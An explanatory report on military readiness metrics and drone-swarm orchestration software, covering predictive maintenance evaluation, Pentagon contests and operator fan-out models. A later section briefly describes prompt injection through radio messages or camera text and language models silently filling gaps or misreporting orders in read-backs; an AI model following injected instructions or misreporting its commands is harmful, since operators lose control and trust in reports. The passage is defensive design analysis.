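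The Air Force's average mission capable rate fell from 71.24 per cent in 2022 to 69.92 in 2023 and 67.15 in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. That average gave every type of aircraft equal weight, so a type with a few dozen aircraft counted as much as one with hundreds. Weighting each type by its numbers gives a 2024 rate of 62 per cent, with about 1,900 of 5,025 aircraft out of action at any time, as Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025) reported.

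Air Force leaders have also said that roughly half the fleet is available on a given day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wilsbach Says Air Force Needs ‘Constant Focus on Readiness’*. This can be consistent with the 62 per cent mission-capable rate, because such rates usually exclude aircraft in depots. If a fifth of the fleet were in depots and 62 per cent of the rest could fly a mission, about half of all aircraft would be available. Comparing one year's mission-capable rate with the next year's availability would therefore show a sharp drop even if readiness had not changed.

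To judge predictive maintenance, readiness rates should be compared with what they would have been without it. The fall in Air Force rates while the service was expanding predictive maintenance therefore doesn't show that it failed. Suppose a squadron's aircraft are ready 65 per cent of the time, under repair 20 per cent and waiting for parts 15 per cent. A new tool cuts repair time by a fifth, which adds four points to the readiness rate. In the same year, a parts shortage raises the time spent waiting from 15 to 21 per cent. The squadron's readiness rate falls to 63 per cent, but without the tool it would have been 59.

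A shortage of maintainers may be limiting what predictive maintenance can do for the Chinook's readiness. The Army credits predictive maintenance with cutting the cost of the helicopter's parts by 23 per cent, yet the CH-47F version missed its mission-capable goal every year from 2015 to 2024. In testimony in March 2026, GAO reported that programme officials linked the aircraft's limited availability to a shortage of depot maintainers. A forecast can't replace those workers. The B-2 bomber has a more extreme shortage, with only two technicians trained to do one kind of maintenance.

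The Air Force is short of parts across the service and believes it needs $14 billion to close the gap, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say*. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink has also complained that some parts last 100 hours when they should last 400, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Meink Orders Shift of Maintenance Effort to High-Priority Fleets*. Good forecasting software would warn mechanics of those failures earlier, but the unit would still need four times as many parts as it would if they lasted 400 hours.

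A fleet's age also affects its readiness, though a younger fleet isn't always a readier one. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* projects that fighters will be available less of the time between 2026 and 2040, even though the fleet will be younger than in 2025, because more of them will be F-35s, which are harder to maintain than earlier fighters were at the same age. The head of the F-35 programme has separately warned that the fleet has outgrown its support system (Scanlon, 2026, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*).

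Success on a few aircraft may reveal little about a whole fleet. The Air Force told GAO it had avoided 84 hours of unscheduled work on eight C-5 transports, or about ten hours per aircraft over nearly two years. The C-5's mission-capable rate fell from 49 per cent in fiscal year 2024 to 37 per cent by April 2026. The saving could be real and still be far too small to affect that rate.

Choosing favourable cases can also mislead about a whole aircraft type. In September 2026, Air Force officials praised the F-35's performance in the Middle East despite concern about its readiness (Ceder, 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). The praise and the concern can both be right, because a force can give deployed squadrons its best aircraft and priority for spare parts, which leaves the squadrons at home worse off.

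Any recovery will be just as hard to interpret. The Air Force has begun a campaign to speed up parts deliveries and depot work for the B-52 and B-1 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*). The B-1 is also one of the aircraft on which the service has used predictive maintenance most, so either effort could explain an improvement in its readiness. The Air Force has also requested $24.7 billion for aircraft sustainment in fiscal year 2027, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force’s New Sustainment Plan* reports that the service is copying the Navy's approach to raising readiness.

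The mission-capable rate can rise even when no additional aircraft are ready. If 60 of a fleet's 100 jets are mission capable and the force retires 20 broken ones, the rate rises to 75 per cent. The Navy since 2022 and the Marine Corps since 2023 have put less emphasis on the rate and more on the number of mission-capable aircraft. That number is harder to inflate by retiring aircraft, but the change makes recent performance harder to compare with earlier goals.

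### Monument and the value of the next dollar

Commanders who want better readiness have to choose between buying parts, hiring mechanics and paying for software. The Pentagon has built an AI tool called Monument to help with part of that choice. Kelleher, the materiel readiness official, described it at a May 2026 panel reported by Luckenbaugh. Monument sorts weapons into categories and estimates what is reducing their readiness. Officials can then say that buying certain parts should raise certain weapons' readiness by a given percentage in a given time.

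Kelleher wants such estimates because the Pentagon has struggled to say "how much readiness your next marginal dollar will buy", and maintenance has therefore lost out to other demands for money. The Pentagon is developing a separate AI tool to find suppliers for the parts that Monument identifies.

Estimating the value of a purchase is harder than counting shortages. Suppose ten aircraft need only a pump, and another ten need both a valve and an actuator. Buying ten pumps would return ten aircraft to service, but buying ten valves alone would return none, because those aircraft would still lack actuators. A list that counted the aircraft missing each part would rank pumps and valves equally.

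Parts also need someone to install them. If a unit receives parts for twenty aircraft but has only enough mechanics to repair twelve, the other eight sets don't improve readiness until mechanics can install them. Kelleher said the shortage of depot workers was already delaying planned work, and that "there's no short-term fix". An estimate from Monument will therefore be too optimistic if it treats labour as unlimited.

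The Pentagon can at least check Monument's estimates, because each one should include a specific improvement and a date. If it records the estimates before it spends the money, it can later compare the predicted gains with the actual ones, as an evaluator does when checking the calibration of a failure forecast. Independent analysts should make the comparison, because the offices that use Monument to argue for money benefit from high estimates.

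### How to run a fair test

The best way to find out whether a tool improves readiness is to introduce it in some squadrons before others and compare them over the same months. The squadrons should fly the same type of aircraft, at a similar rate and in similar climates. If squadrons with the tool rise from 58 to 60 per cent mission capable while those without it fall from 59 to 55, a before-and-after comparison of the squadrons with the tool would show a gain of two percentage points. Subtracting the four-point fall in the other squadrons gives an estimated gain of six points, because it allows for whatever lowered readiness in the squadrons without the tool.

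A force could test the tool without permanently denying it to anyone. For example, it could divide twelve squadrons into four groups and give the tool to one more group every six months, in an order chosen by lottery. If commanders chose the order, they might start with the best-run squadrons, which would make the tool look good, or with the most troubled ones, which could hide its effect, or exaggerate it if those squadrons recovered for other reasons. Warnings of dangerous faults should go to every squadron from the start.

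Other changes should not reach squadrons in the same order as the AI tool. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* says that the Osprey's new input quill assembly is due in late 2027. If the squadrons that get the AI tool first also get the new assemblies first, no comparison will separate the two effects. The evaluators could finish the main test before the assemblies arrive, or use a separate lottery to decide which squadrons get them first.

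The mission-capable rate varies too much to be the main measure in such a test. Suppose the change in a squadron's rate from one half-year to the next has a standard deviation of 8 points for reasons unrelated to the tool. With six squadrons in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a true gain of 3 points could easily go undetected. Detecting that gain reliably from one such comparison would take about 110 squadrons in each group, far more than the Marines have. Repeated measurements would help, but the evaluators also need an outcome that the tool affects more directly.

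The rate of failures per flight hour among the parts the tool monitors is a better measure. If those parts fail 400 times in 20,000 flight hours without the tool and 300 times in 20,000 hours with it, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the failures are largely independent. If failures fall just as much among unmonitored parts on the same aircraft, the cause is probably something other than the tool, such as gentler flying or better mechanics.

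The evaluators also have to count what the tool costs. At the earlier prices of $20,000 for a replacement and $400,000 for a failure, preventing 100 failures saves $40 million, enough to pay for 2,000 additional replacements. Evaluators who counted only failures would approve a tool that required 5,000 additional replacements. They also have to count mechanics' time, including the hours spent checking false alarms.

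The office testing the tool needs to set all these measures before the test begins, along with the baseline period and the size of gain that would justify buying the tool for everyone. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure happened to improve. If the tool has no effect and the office tracks twenty independent measures, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual one-in-twenty test of statistical significance.

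It would also help to give one group of squadrons cleaner data and simpler forecasts, but no AI. In RAND's study of spare parts for the A-10C, updating the old method's data achieved nearly as much as machine learning. Without such a group, a force could pay for AI when most of the benefit came from correcting its records.

Shared spares are the hardest problem in designing the test. A squadron that gets earlier warnings will order parts earlier, and may take them from a common stock before other squadrons know they need them. If this raises the readiness rate by four points in squadrons with the tool and lowers it by four in equally large squadrons without it, the test will show a gain of eight points although the fleet is no readier than before. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reserving a fair share of spares for each group, and can check whether total readiness rises as more squadrons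 get the tool.

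## Turning one person's orders into the actions of many drones

Software that directs a group of drones carries out most of an order itself, whereas maintenance software leaves the repair to a mechanic. It has to work out which vehicle goes where, what to report and when to interrupt the operator. AI Spectrum India, a small news site, gives an example of the orders the Pentagon wants an orchestrator to handle. An operator might ask a mixed group of drones to scan a coastline, give priority to fast-moving craft, keep radio silence, stay out of a certain zone and report back within minutes.

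Two of those instructions conflict, because the drones can't keep radio silence and also report within minutes, unless the operator meant silence only until they find something. A human crew would probably assume the operator meant that, or ask. An orchestrator also has to ask or guess, and a wrong guess goes out to every vehicle at once.

### One search order from start to finish

Suppose an operator wants a small aircraft and two boats, all uncrewed, to search 45 km of coast, out to 10 km from the shore, for boats travelling faster than 25 knots. The vehicles must stay out of a fishing harbour, finish within an hour, and report any fast boat to the operator within two minutes. These limits matter as much as the goal, because the software may do anything that they don't rule out.

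The software first displays its interpretation of the order, which the operator confirms or corrects. "Search" could mean a single pass or a continuous watch, and in this case the software interprets it as a single pass. A boat at 25 knots crosses the 10 km strip in about 13 minutes, so a single pass will miss many boats that cross while the drones are elsewhere. A continuous watch would catch nearly all of them but would need several times as many drones.

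Next, it divides the area. The area a vehicle can search in an hour is roughly its speed times the width of the strip its sensors cover. If the aircraft flies at 90 km/h and its sensors cover a strip 5 km wide, it can search 450 square kilometres an hour. A boat travelling at 30 km/h with a radar strip 10 km wide can search 300. If the coast is divided into three sections, each 15 km long, the aircraft needs 20 minutes to search one and a boat needs 30.

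The software then assigns a vehicle to each section. This table shows how many minutes after the order each vehicle would finish each section, including the journey there:

| Vehicle | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Boat 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Boat 2 | 65 | 45 | 60 |

The obvious method is to repeatedly pick the lowest remaining number in the table. The aircraft gets the north and boat 2 gets the middle. That leaves the south to boat 1, which finishes after 90 minutes, half an hour past the limit. The method wastes the aircraft's speed on a section that boat 1 could have reached just as easily.

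An auction does better. Each vehicle bids for the section it can search most quickly, and its bid is the number of extra minutes its second-quickest section would take. The aircraft bids 10 for the north, but boat 1 bids 30 and wins it. Boat 2 bids 15 for the middle and wins it unopposed. The aircraft then compares the sections again, adding each winning bid to its own search time. The totals are 20 + 30 = 50 for the north, 30 + 15 = 45 for the middle, and 40 for the south, which has no other bidder. The aircraft takes the south, and the whole search finishes in 45 minutes, which no other assignment of one section to each vehicle can beat.

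Bids can also account for battery charge or sensor quality. But an auction assigns work well only if the estimates behind the bids are accurate. If boat 1's estimate leaves out a strong current, the boat may win a section that it can't finish in time.

Once the vehicles have their sections, software on board each one steers it. The assignments change only when something happens, and the operator may not give another order for half an hour. The software also determines which boats count as fast. If it measures a boat's position twice, a minute apart, and each measurement is off by up to 50 metres, the calculated speed can be wrong by about three knots. A boat doing 23 knots could then trigger a report, and one doing 27 could go unreported.

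A useful report gives the fast boat's position, the time, the estimated speed and which drone saw it. It should also state how much of the area the drones have searched, because "no fast boats seen" means little without that. If the aircraft and a drone boat both detect the same fast boat, the orchestrator should merge their reports so that the operator doesn't look for a second one.

Suppose the aircraft fails after 20 minutes, just as it reaches the southern section. The software offers that section to the boats. Boat 1 could finish it 90 minutes after the original order and boat 2 could finish it after 75, so the software chooses boat 2. But that would exceed the one-hour limit. Because a person set that limit, the software should ask the operator whether to accept the delay, stop at an hour or send another vehicle, rather than extend the limit itself. If the search stops at an hour, the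 boats will have covered five-sixths of the area. With sensors that detect 90 per cent of the fast boats they pass, the group would have about a 75 per cent chance of finding a given fast boat, before allowing for its movement.

### Planning in one place or among the drones

A single computer could run that auction for all three vehicles, or the vehicles could run it among themselves by exchanging bids. Many designs combine the two.

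| | Central planning | Distributed coordination | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Good overall plans, but every change has to go through one computer | Quick local changes, though a large group takes longer to agree | Slower first plan, quick local repairs |
| Dependence on links | Every vehicle needs a link to the centre | Vehicles need links to their neighbours | The central link matters most at the start |
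| Ease of understanding | The operator can inspect one plan | No single computer need hold the whole plan | Clear first plan, with rules that limit later changes |

Calculation rarely slows a central planner down. Ten vehicles and ten sections can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, but standard methods find the best pairing without trying them all. The problem becomes much harder if each vehicle can take several sections in any order, so planners then usually look for a good answer instead of the best one. For a group at sea, collecting every vehicle's position and sending back new instructions may take longer than the calculation.

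Distributed coordination avoids that delay but can leave the vehicles with conflicting information. Suppose the aircraft searching the south loses contact with the boats. If the boats are programmed to treat lost contact as a failure, one of them will search the south a second time even when the aircraft is working normally, which wastes fuel. If they are programmed to treat the aircraft as still searching and it has crashed, no vehicle searches the south. Duplicate effort is usually the better mistake in a search, so it makes sense to treat a section as unsearched until a vehicle reports that it has finished.

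The group also needs a rule for how long to wait before treating a silent vehicle as lost. A longer wait reduces false alarms when a hill blocks the radio, but it delays the response to a real loss. Maintenance planners make the same compromise when they set an alarm threshold.

BAE Systems, the British defence company, favours the distributed approach. Its sales page *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) describes a controller in which each vehicle makes decisions locally and the others reorganise if one drops out. The company says it has already demonstrated coordinated behaviour across several air and ground systems, but it gives no figures for how many vehicles took part or how often they coordinated correctly. It also admits that drone swarms are "a long way from being deployed in reality".

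Scout AI, an American company, describes something closer to central planning. According to NextGen Defense, its Fury Orchestrator checks a mission plan, gives each vehicle a role, monitors progress, adjusts tasks and writes a report afterwards. These are also the vendor's claims. An advantage of this design is that the same software makes the plan and keeps the record. In a distributed group, an investigator may have to piece together logs from twenty vehicles whose clocks are not synchronized, and the most important log may have been lost when its boat sank.

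A mixture suits the coastal search well. The operator approves the three sections before the vehicles leave, and the vehicles may swap sections or take over one another's as long as they stay within the approved area and time. The operator then knows what the group is allowed to do without having to follow every swap.

### Selecting, calling plays and speaking

Some interfaces work like a strategy video game. The operator draws a box around several drones on a map, then clicks on a place or a command. In *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, Krishnan and Ting (2026) describe an Android app of this kind, which they introduced in 2014 and modelled on games such as StarCraft II. This kind of interface makes clear which drones the operator means and where they should go, but it occupies the operator's hands and eyes, and the number of clicks grows with the number of groups.

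Clicking can also make an incomplete order look complete. If an operator sends five drones to one point on the map, they can't all occupy it. The 2014 app handled this by adding a random offset at the destination. Krishnan and Ting now propose software that calculates a separate final position for each drone, so that one click still produces a sensible arrangement.

Another approach borrows from team sports, where a captain calls a play that everyone has practised. An operator might choose "coastal search" from a short list and fill in the area, the deadline and what speed counts as fast. The software already has rules for how the vehicles should divide the area and what to do if one fails. Plays are quick to call, and their limited number makes them easy to test in advance, but the situation may not match any play on the list. AI Spectrum India reports that the Pentagon's contest calls for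 software that selects actions from "platform playbooks", so an interface that accepts ordinary speech may still rely on plays.

Plain language can express orders that would take many clicks, such as "do the same again, but further out, and ignore the ferry". Speech is also faster than typing, since at ordinary rates a 20-word order takes about eight seconds to say and thirty to type. Breaking Defense adds that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, not on a keyboard and a screen. But battlefields are noisy, and a place is often easier to show than to describe. Reading out the coordinates of a four-cornered search area takes far longer than drawing it with a finger.

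The best interface may combine several methods. The Pentagon's contest asks for voice, text and haptic (touch-based) input. Strachan writes in *Team Players* that the US Naval Research Laboratory has explored using language together with gestures, touch and visual displays, and has also looked at differences in accent. Strachan also describes an Army system called JUDI, for Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which lets a soldier and a robot hold a two-way conversation, so the robot can ask what the soldier meant by an ambiguous order. Divers cannot easily speak or type, so researchers have developed hand signals for telling an undersea drone to move, survey or hold its position.

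Voice control of drones already exists on a small scale. Primordial Labs, a company in New Haven, sells a voice interface called Anura and says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. It has also shown them to reporters, including some from Breaking Defense. A demonstration with a few drones and a cooperative speaker is a much easier test than using voice control amid the noise and stress of combat.

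### What language models add, and how they misread orders

JUDI uses statistical classifiers, which infer what a speaker intends from examples of earlier commands. A language model can handle a much wider range of wording, including conditions, corrections and references to earlier orders. This is the main reason to think that someone without special training could command a group of drones.

The same flexibility creates the main risk. Strachan points out that language models tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions, whereas a robot needs a precise, unambiguous task. The contest's sample order to wait unless a threat crosses a named line doesn't specify what to do if one does. A model might have the drones alert the operator, retreat or pursue the threat, and any of these would be consistent with the order's wording.

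Another sample command, quoted by Breaking Defense, is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation in which each craft sits behind and to the left of the one ahead. The range is clear on a screen, but "one to five" spoken aloud sounds almost the same as "one, two, five". If a speech recogniser confuses the two, the language model receives a sensible command with no sign of the error, and crafts 3 and 4 could stay where they are.

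Strachan also lists weak reasoning about time and mismatches between language and physical reality. In the coastal search, an operator might say, "If the aircraft hasn't reported by the time the boats finish, send boat 1 back to the north." The model has to account for the boats finishing at different times and determine which finish time counts. It might also send boat 1 straight across a sandbank because the order doesn't mention it.

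A fixed set of permitted commands prevents some of these errors. In Krishnan and Ting's proposal, a language model receives the operator's words, the selected drones and the state of the map, and must produce a sequence of commands from that set. Software validates the sequence before it reaches the drones. Ordinary code can check whether a destination is on land, whether the battery will last and whether the route enters the fishing harbour. If it does this every time, the language model doesn't need to be reliable at these checks.

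Validation can't catch a command that is allowed but wrong. If the operator says "north" and the model selects the south, every check may pass. Catching this error requires a read-back, in which the software states what it is about to do and waits for approval. The software should generate the read-back from the final commands. If it merely repeats the operator's "search the north" while sending the boats south, the operator will approve the mistake. Ordinary code that turns each command into a fixed phrase and draws the route on a map is safer than asking the same language model to summarise its own work.

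Small error rates add up over a shift. If a system misreads 2 per cent of orders and an operator gives 50, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one misread order. If read-backs catch nine of every ten errors, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The operator will catch fewer errors if every trivial order needs approval, because people who approve things all day stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to require a read-back when an order would send vehicles a long way or relax a limit, and to let "stop" take effect at once.

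Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was meant to treat only as information. An orchestrator might take in radio messages, reports from other units or writing visible in a camera image. A sound design treats all of this as data and accepts orders only from an identified operator. The fixed command set also limits what a manipulated model could request. Strachan adds that language models don't inherently understand international law or rules of engagement, so any delegated authority should be explicit, limited and reversible.

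### Air, surface and undersea

The same search order works differently for each kind of vehicle. Small aircraft are fast but can't stay up for long. One that can fly for 90 minutes and spends 20 minutes travelling each way has 50 minutes over the search area. If a battery change takes 10 minutes, two such aircraft taking turns are just enough to keep one there continuously, with no margin for a headwind. Much of the software's work is therefore scheduling, and an operator who wants to watch one spot continuously should ask how many aircraft that will take. Delays also matter more for fast vehicles. During a ten-second read-back, an aircraft at 90 km/h travels 250 metres, while a boat at 30 km/h travels about 83.

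Boats can stay out much longer, but they share the water with other people. Under the international collision rules, a power-driven vessel must normally keep out of the way of another that is crossing from its right. If a ferry approaches boat 2 from that side, boat 2 should slow down or turn, whatever its search plan requires. With a ten-minute detour, it would finish its section in 55 minutes instead of 45, and a second detour would take it past the one-hour limit. The planner needs to allow for these delays, and the operator shouldn't be able to override the collision rules with a hurried order. In a group, a boat that turns to avoid the ferry may cut across the boat beside it.

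Undersea drones can exchange very little data, because they have to communicate mainly by sound. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an operator who messages a drone 15 km away must wait at least 20 seconds for a reply. An acoustic link might carry 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, a 100-byte report takes less than a second to send, but a one-megabyte photograph takes more than two hours. Light can carry far more data than sound, but only over short distances.

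A nearby surface boat can relay messages by converting them between sound and radio. Strachan describes a fictional scene where drones wait at docks on the seabed and receive their orders through a fibre-optic cable. One drone returns to an optical receiver on the cable to send images ashore. This system would work only near places where someone had already installed the equipment.

Away from such equipment, an undersea drone may be out of contact for hours. It can still listen for the propellers of fast boats, but if it surfaces to report every four hours, the operator will hear about a boat two hours late on average. It therefore can't meet the two-minute reporting rule, and the orchestrator shouldn't offer it a section in this search. It could instead spend the day before the search recording how many boats usually pass, which would help the operator decide where to send the other drones.

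Supervising an undersea drone therefore consists mostly of planning. Before launch, the operator sets the route, the depth, what to record, when to surface and which conditions should end the mission early. At 6 km/h, a drone with a wrong heading can travel 24 km in the four hours before anyone can correct it. Language models could still help at this stage. Strachan describes Word2Wave, from the University of Florida, and OceanChat, from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame, which turn written or spoken instructions into structured mission plans for undersea vehicles. The operator also has time to check such a plan properly, for example by running it in a simulator, whereas an aircraft's operator may not have enough time to do so.

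### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The largest public effort to build software of this kind is the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a unit under US Special Operations Command. The challenge offers up to $100 million in prize money, which DIU expected to divide among several companies.

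An earlier Pentagon programme, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of drones but missed an August delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. In field exercises, software often failed to identify targets or to coordinate groups of vehicles, according to a newspaper investigation relayed by WJBC, a radio station. Older trials were modest. Defense One describes a Navy test called SWARM, in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and another called LOCUST, in which the movements were choreographed.

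Companies had until 25 January to apply for the contest, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being notified. The work then ran in stages called sprints, each harder than the last, over a planned six months. Companies that failed a sprint were eliminated, and no new companies could join after the first. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, promised that companies that performed would "move immediately into follow-on contracts". This schedule favoured companies that already had a working product, which may be deliberate, since DIU asked for "market-ready" software.

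The contest has five phases, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The first involves only software. Later phases use real vehicles and add "target-related awareness and sharing", and the last covers what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". So the contest extends to the use of weapons, although its early phases resemble the coastal search.

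NextGen Defense reports that entrants may supply only software, which must work with the military's existing vehicles after minimal modification. The limits an operator sets must apply to the whole group. The orchestrator must keep working when communication links are intermittent, and the guidance quoted by Breaking Defense says it may eventually have to run without access to remote computers. That would be difficult for a language model, because the largest ones need far more computing power than a small boat or a soldier's tablet can provide. AI Spectrum India reports that the software must also translate speech into a common command format and keep detailed logs for later review.

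The guidance requires the display to give a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". Suppose a boat travelling at 30 km/h last sent its position six minutes ago. A map that still shows it there as a steady green dot is misleading, because the boat could be anywhere within 3 km of that point and may not receive an order to stop. A better map would show the age of the last message and a growing circle around the last position. It would also distinguish an order that the software has sent from one that the boat has acknowledged. The acknowledged radio messages in Krishnan and Ting's design make that distinction possible.

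Most of what is known about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among a small group selected to compete, and DroneDJ reports that they were expected to work on the whole project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) says OpenAI partnered with two of the selected companies. One was Applied Intuition, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Two of Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

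Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had also applied to the contest, while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. According to The Decoder, the company wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight, or for domestic surveillance. Days before Bloomberg's report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with the company.

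Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control how the drones behave. This limit is sensible, but it is weaker if the model can fill gaps in an order. If the model turns "search the coast" into a continuous watch, or "fast" into 15 knots, it has set part of the mission that the operator left open. The limit is much stronger if the model can choose only from fixed commands and the operator has to supply any missing details. It isn't clear from public reports whether OpenAI's part of the system works that way.

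In June 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum from the Secretary's office, set up a new office for uncrewed systems. The office's chief operating officer, Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, spoke for the orchestrator project in a Pentagon update on 19 November. He said the work with industry was producing capabilities that "cut operator workload", but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports no measurements to support this.

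On the original six-month schedule, the sprints should have ended by about August. According to the November update, which listed no winners, the Pentagon would publish the results once the challenge was complete. It would be useful to know how often the software misread an order, and how often operators believed a drone would obey them when it was out of reach, because prize totals will show little about whether the software works.

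## Working out how many drones one person can supervise

Anyone who claims that an orchestrator reduces an operator's workload should be able to say how many drones the operator can supervise with and without it. The usual measure is fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise without a drop in performance.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps doing its job acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard.

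Suppose a drone does well for 120 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of attention. Each cycle lasts 140 seconds, and the drone takes up 20 of them, or one-seventh of the operator's time. The operator can therefore look after seven such drones. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Designers can raise fan-out by making drones that need attention less often or take less time to instruct, but neither change always helps. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but being slower does not help if the task is to arrive quickly. A robot that accepts very detailed instructions may run longer by itself, yet take so long to instruct that the operator saves no time.

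Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a commander decides that a drone may drift 50 metres off its route instead of 10, the formula gives a higher fan-out even though neither the drone nor the operator has improved, so a fan-out figure is hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used.

Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's results stop improving. Olsen and Wood used simulated robots in *Fan-out*, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance on their search task levelled off at about eight robots. Results can level off before the operator reaches their limit. For example, if a search has only two targets, a third robot adds little, however skilled the operator is.

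### Waiting and not noticing

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds before the operator gets to it, fan-out falls from seven to four.

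A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. To measure both delays, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Nine were officers or officer cadets, and none had flown drones on operations. After about two hours of training, each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen.

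Three participants used each of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule as text, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, so the human was on the loop.

Lack of awareness caused much more delay than queueing. The researchers recorded an average of 35 seconds in which a drone waited for the operator to finish with another, and 264 seconds in which a drone needed help while the operator was not helping any drone. Including both delays cut the predicted fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent. The cut was smallest for the most automated version, so automation reduced the problem but did not remove it.

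The version that warned of busy periods did badly in the harder session. Its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. With three people per version, this result is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to test a feature that seems helpful before assuming that it lets one person supervise more drones.

Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected figure as an upper limit. It is also partly circular, because waiting time depends on the number of drones. A wait measured with four drones can't be used to predict what would happen with twelve.

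Operators can also misjudge how long a drone can operate alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the period a robot can operate by itself and the period the human thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated fan-out, and the paper's new model was more accurate. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), found the same result with a different task.

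The distinction matters for training. If an operator checks the drones in the example every 40 seconds when they could run for 120, each drone takes up a third of the operator's time and fan-out is three instead of seven. An operator who trusts them to run for 240 seconds seems to manage thirteen, but each drone then spends nearly half its time below standard.

### Why a swarm needs a different calculation

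Fan-out describes independent, identical robots that a person attends to one at a time. A swarm differs in two ways, one of which raises the number of drones a person can supervise while the other lowers it.

First, one order can direct many drones. If a 20-second order covers ten drones, it takes two seconds per drone, and the formula gives a fan-out of 61. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports a test, during a 2021 exercise, of whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles, which would be impractical if each needed separate instructions.

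Second, drones that work together can get in each other's way. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* notes that if the human has to manage the coordination, the effort grows faster than the number of robots. Five drones form 10 pairs that could conflict, and ten drones form 45. Orders can also interfere with each other. A swarm may need time to settle after a command, so an operator who gives another immediately can make matters worse, which is the opposite of what neglect time implies.

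*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extended the newer fan-out model to group control. Operators of large teams had to command robots in groups, but this made it harder to see what individual robots were doing and to direct them.

Once software does the routine steering and coordination, most of the operator's work is handling exceptions, such as an unidentified boat or a drone with a low battery. These arrive at irregular times and form a queue.

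### The queue

Suppose each drone raises a question every 10 minutes on average, and each question takes the operator 15 seconds. Thirty drones raise three questions a minute, which take 45 seconds to answer, so the operator is busy 75 per cent of the time. If questions arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the standard queueing formula is:

average wait = average answering time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

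For 30 drones this gives 15 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 45 seconds. The same model gives the share of questions that wait more than a minute:

| Drones | Operator's time needed | Average wait | Questions that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 per cent | 5 seconds | 1 per cent |
| 20 | 50 per cent | 15 seconds | 7 per cent |
| 30 | 75 per cent | 45 seconds | 28 per cent |
| 36 | 90 per cent | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 60 per cent |
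| 50 | 125 per cent | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

Going from 20 to 30 drones increases the operator's work by half but triples the average wait. With 50 drones, five questions arrive each minute and the operator can answer only four, so the backlog grows by about 60 questions an hour.

In practice, a drone that is waiting for an answer may stop and raise no further questions. If so, the backlog levels off, with about 11 of the 50 drones waiting or getting an answer at any moment and about 39 working. With 40 drones, about 35 would be working, so the last ten add only about four working drones.

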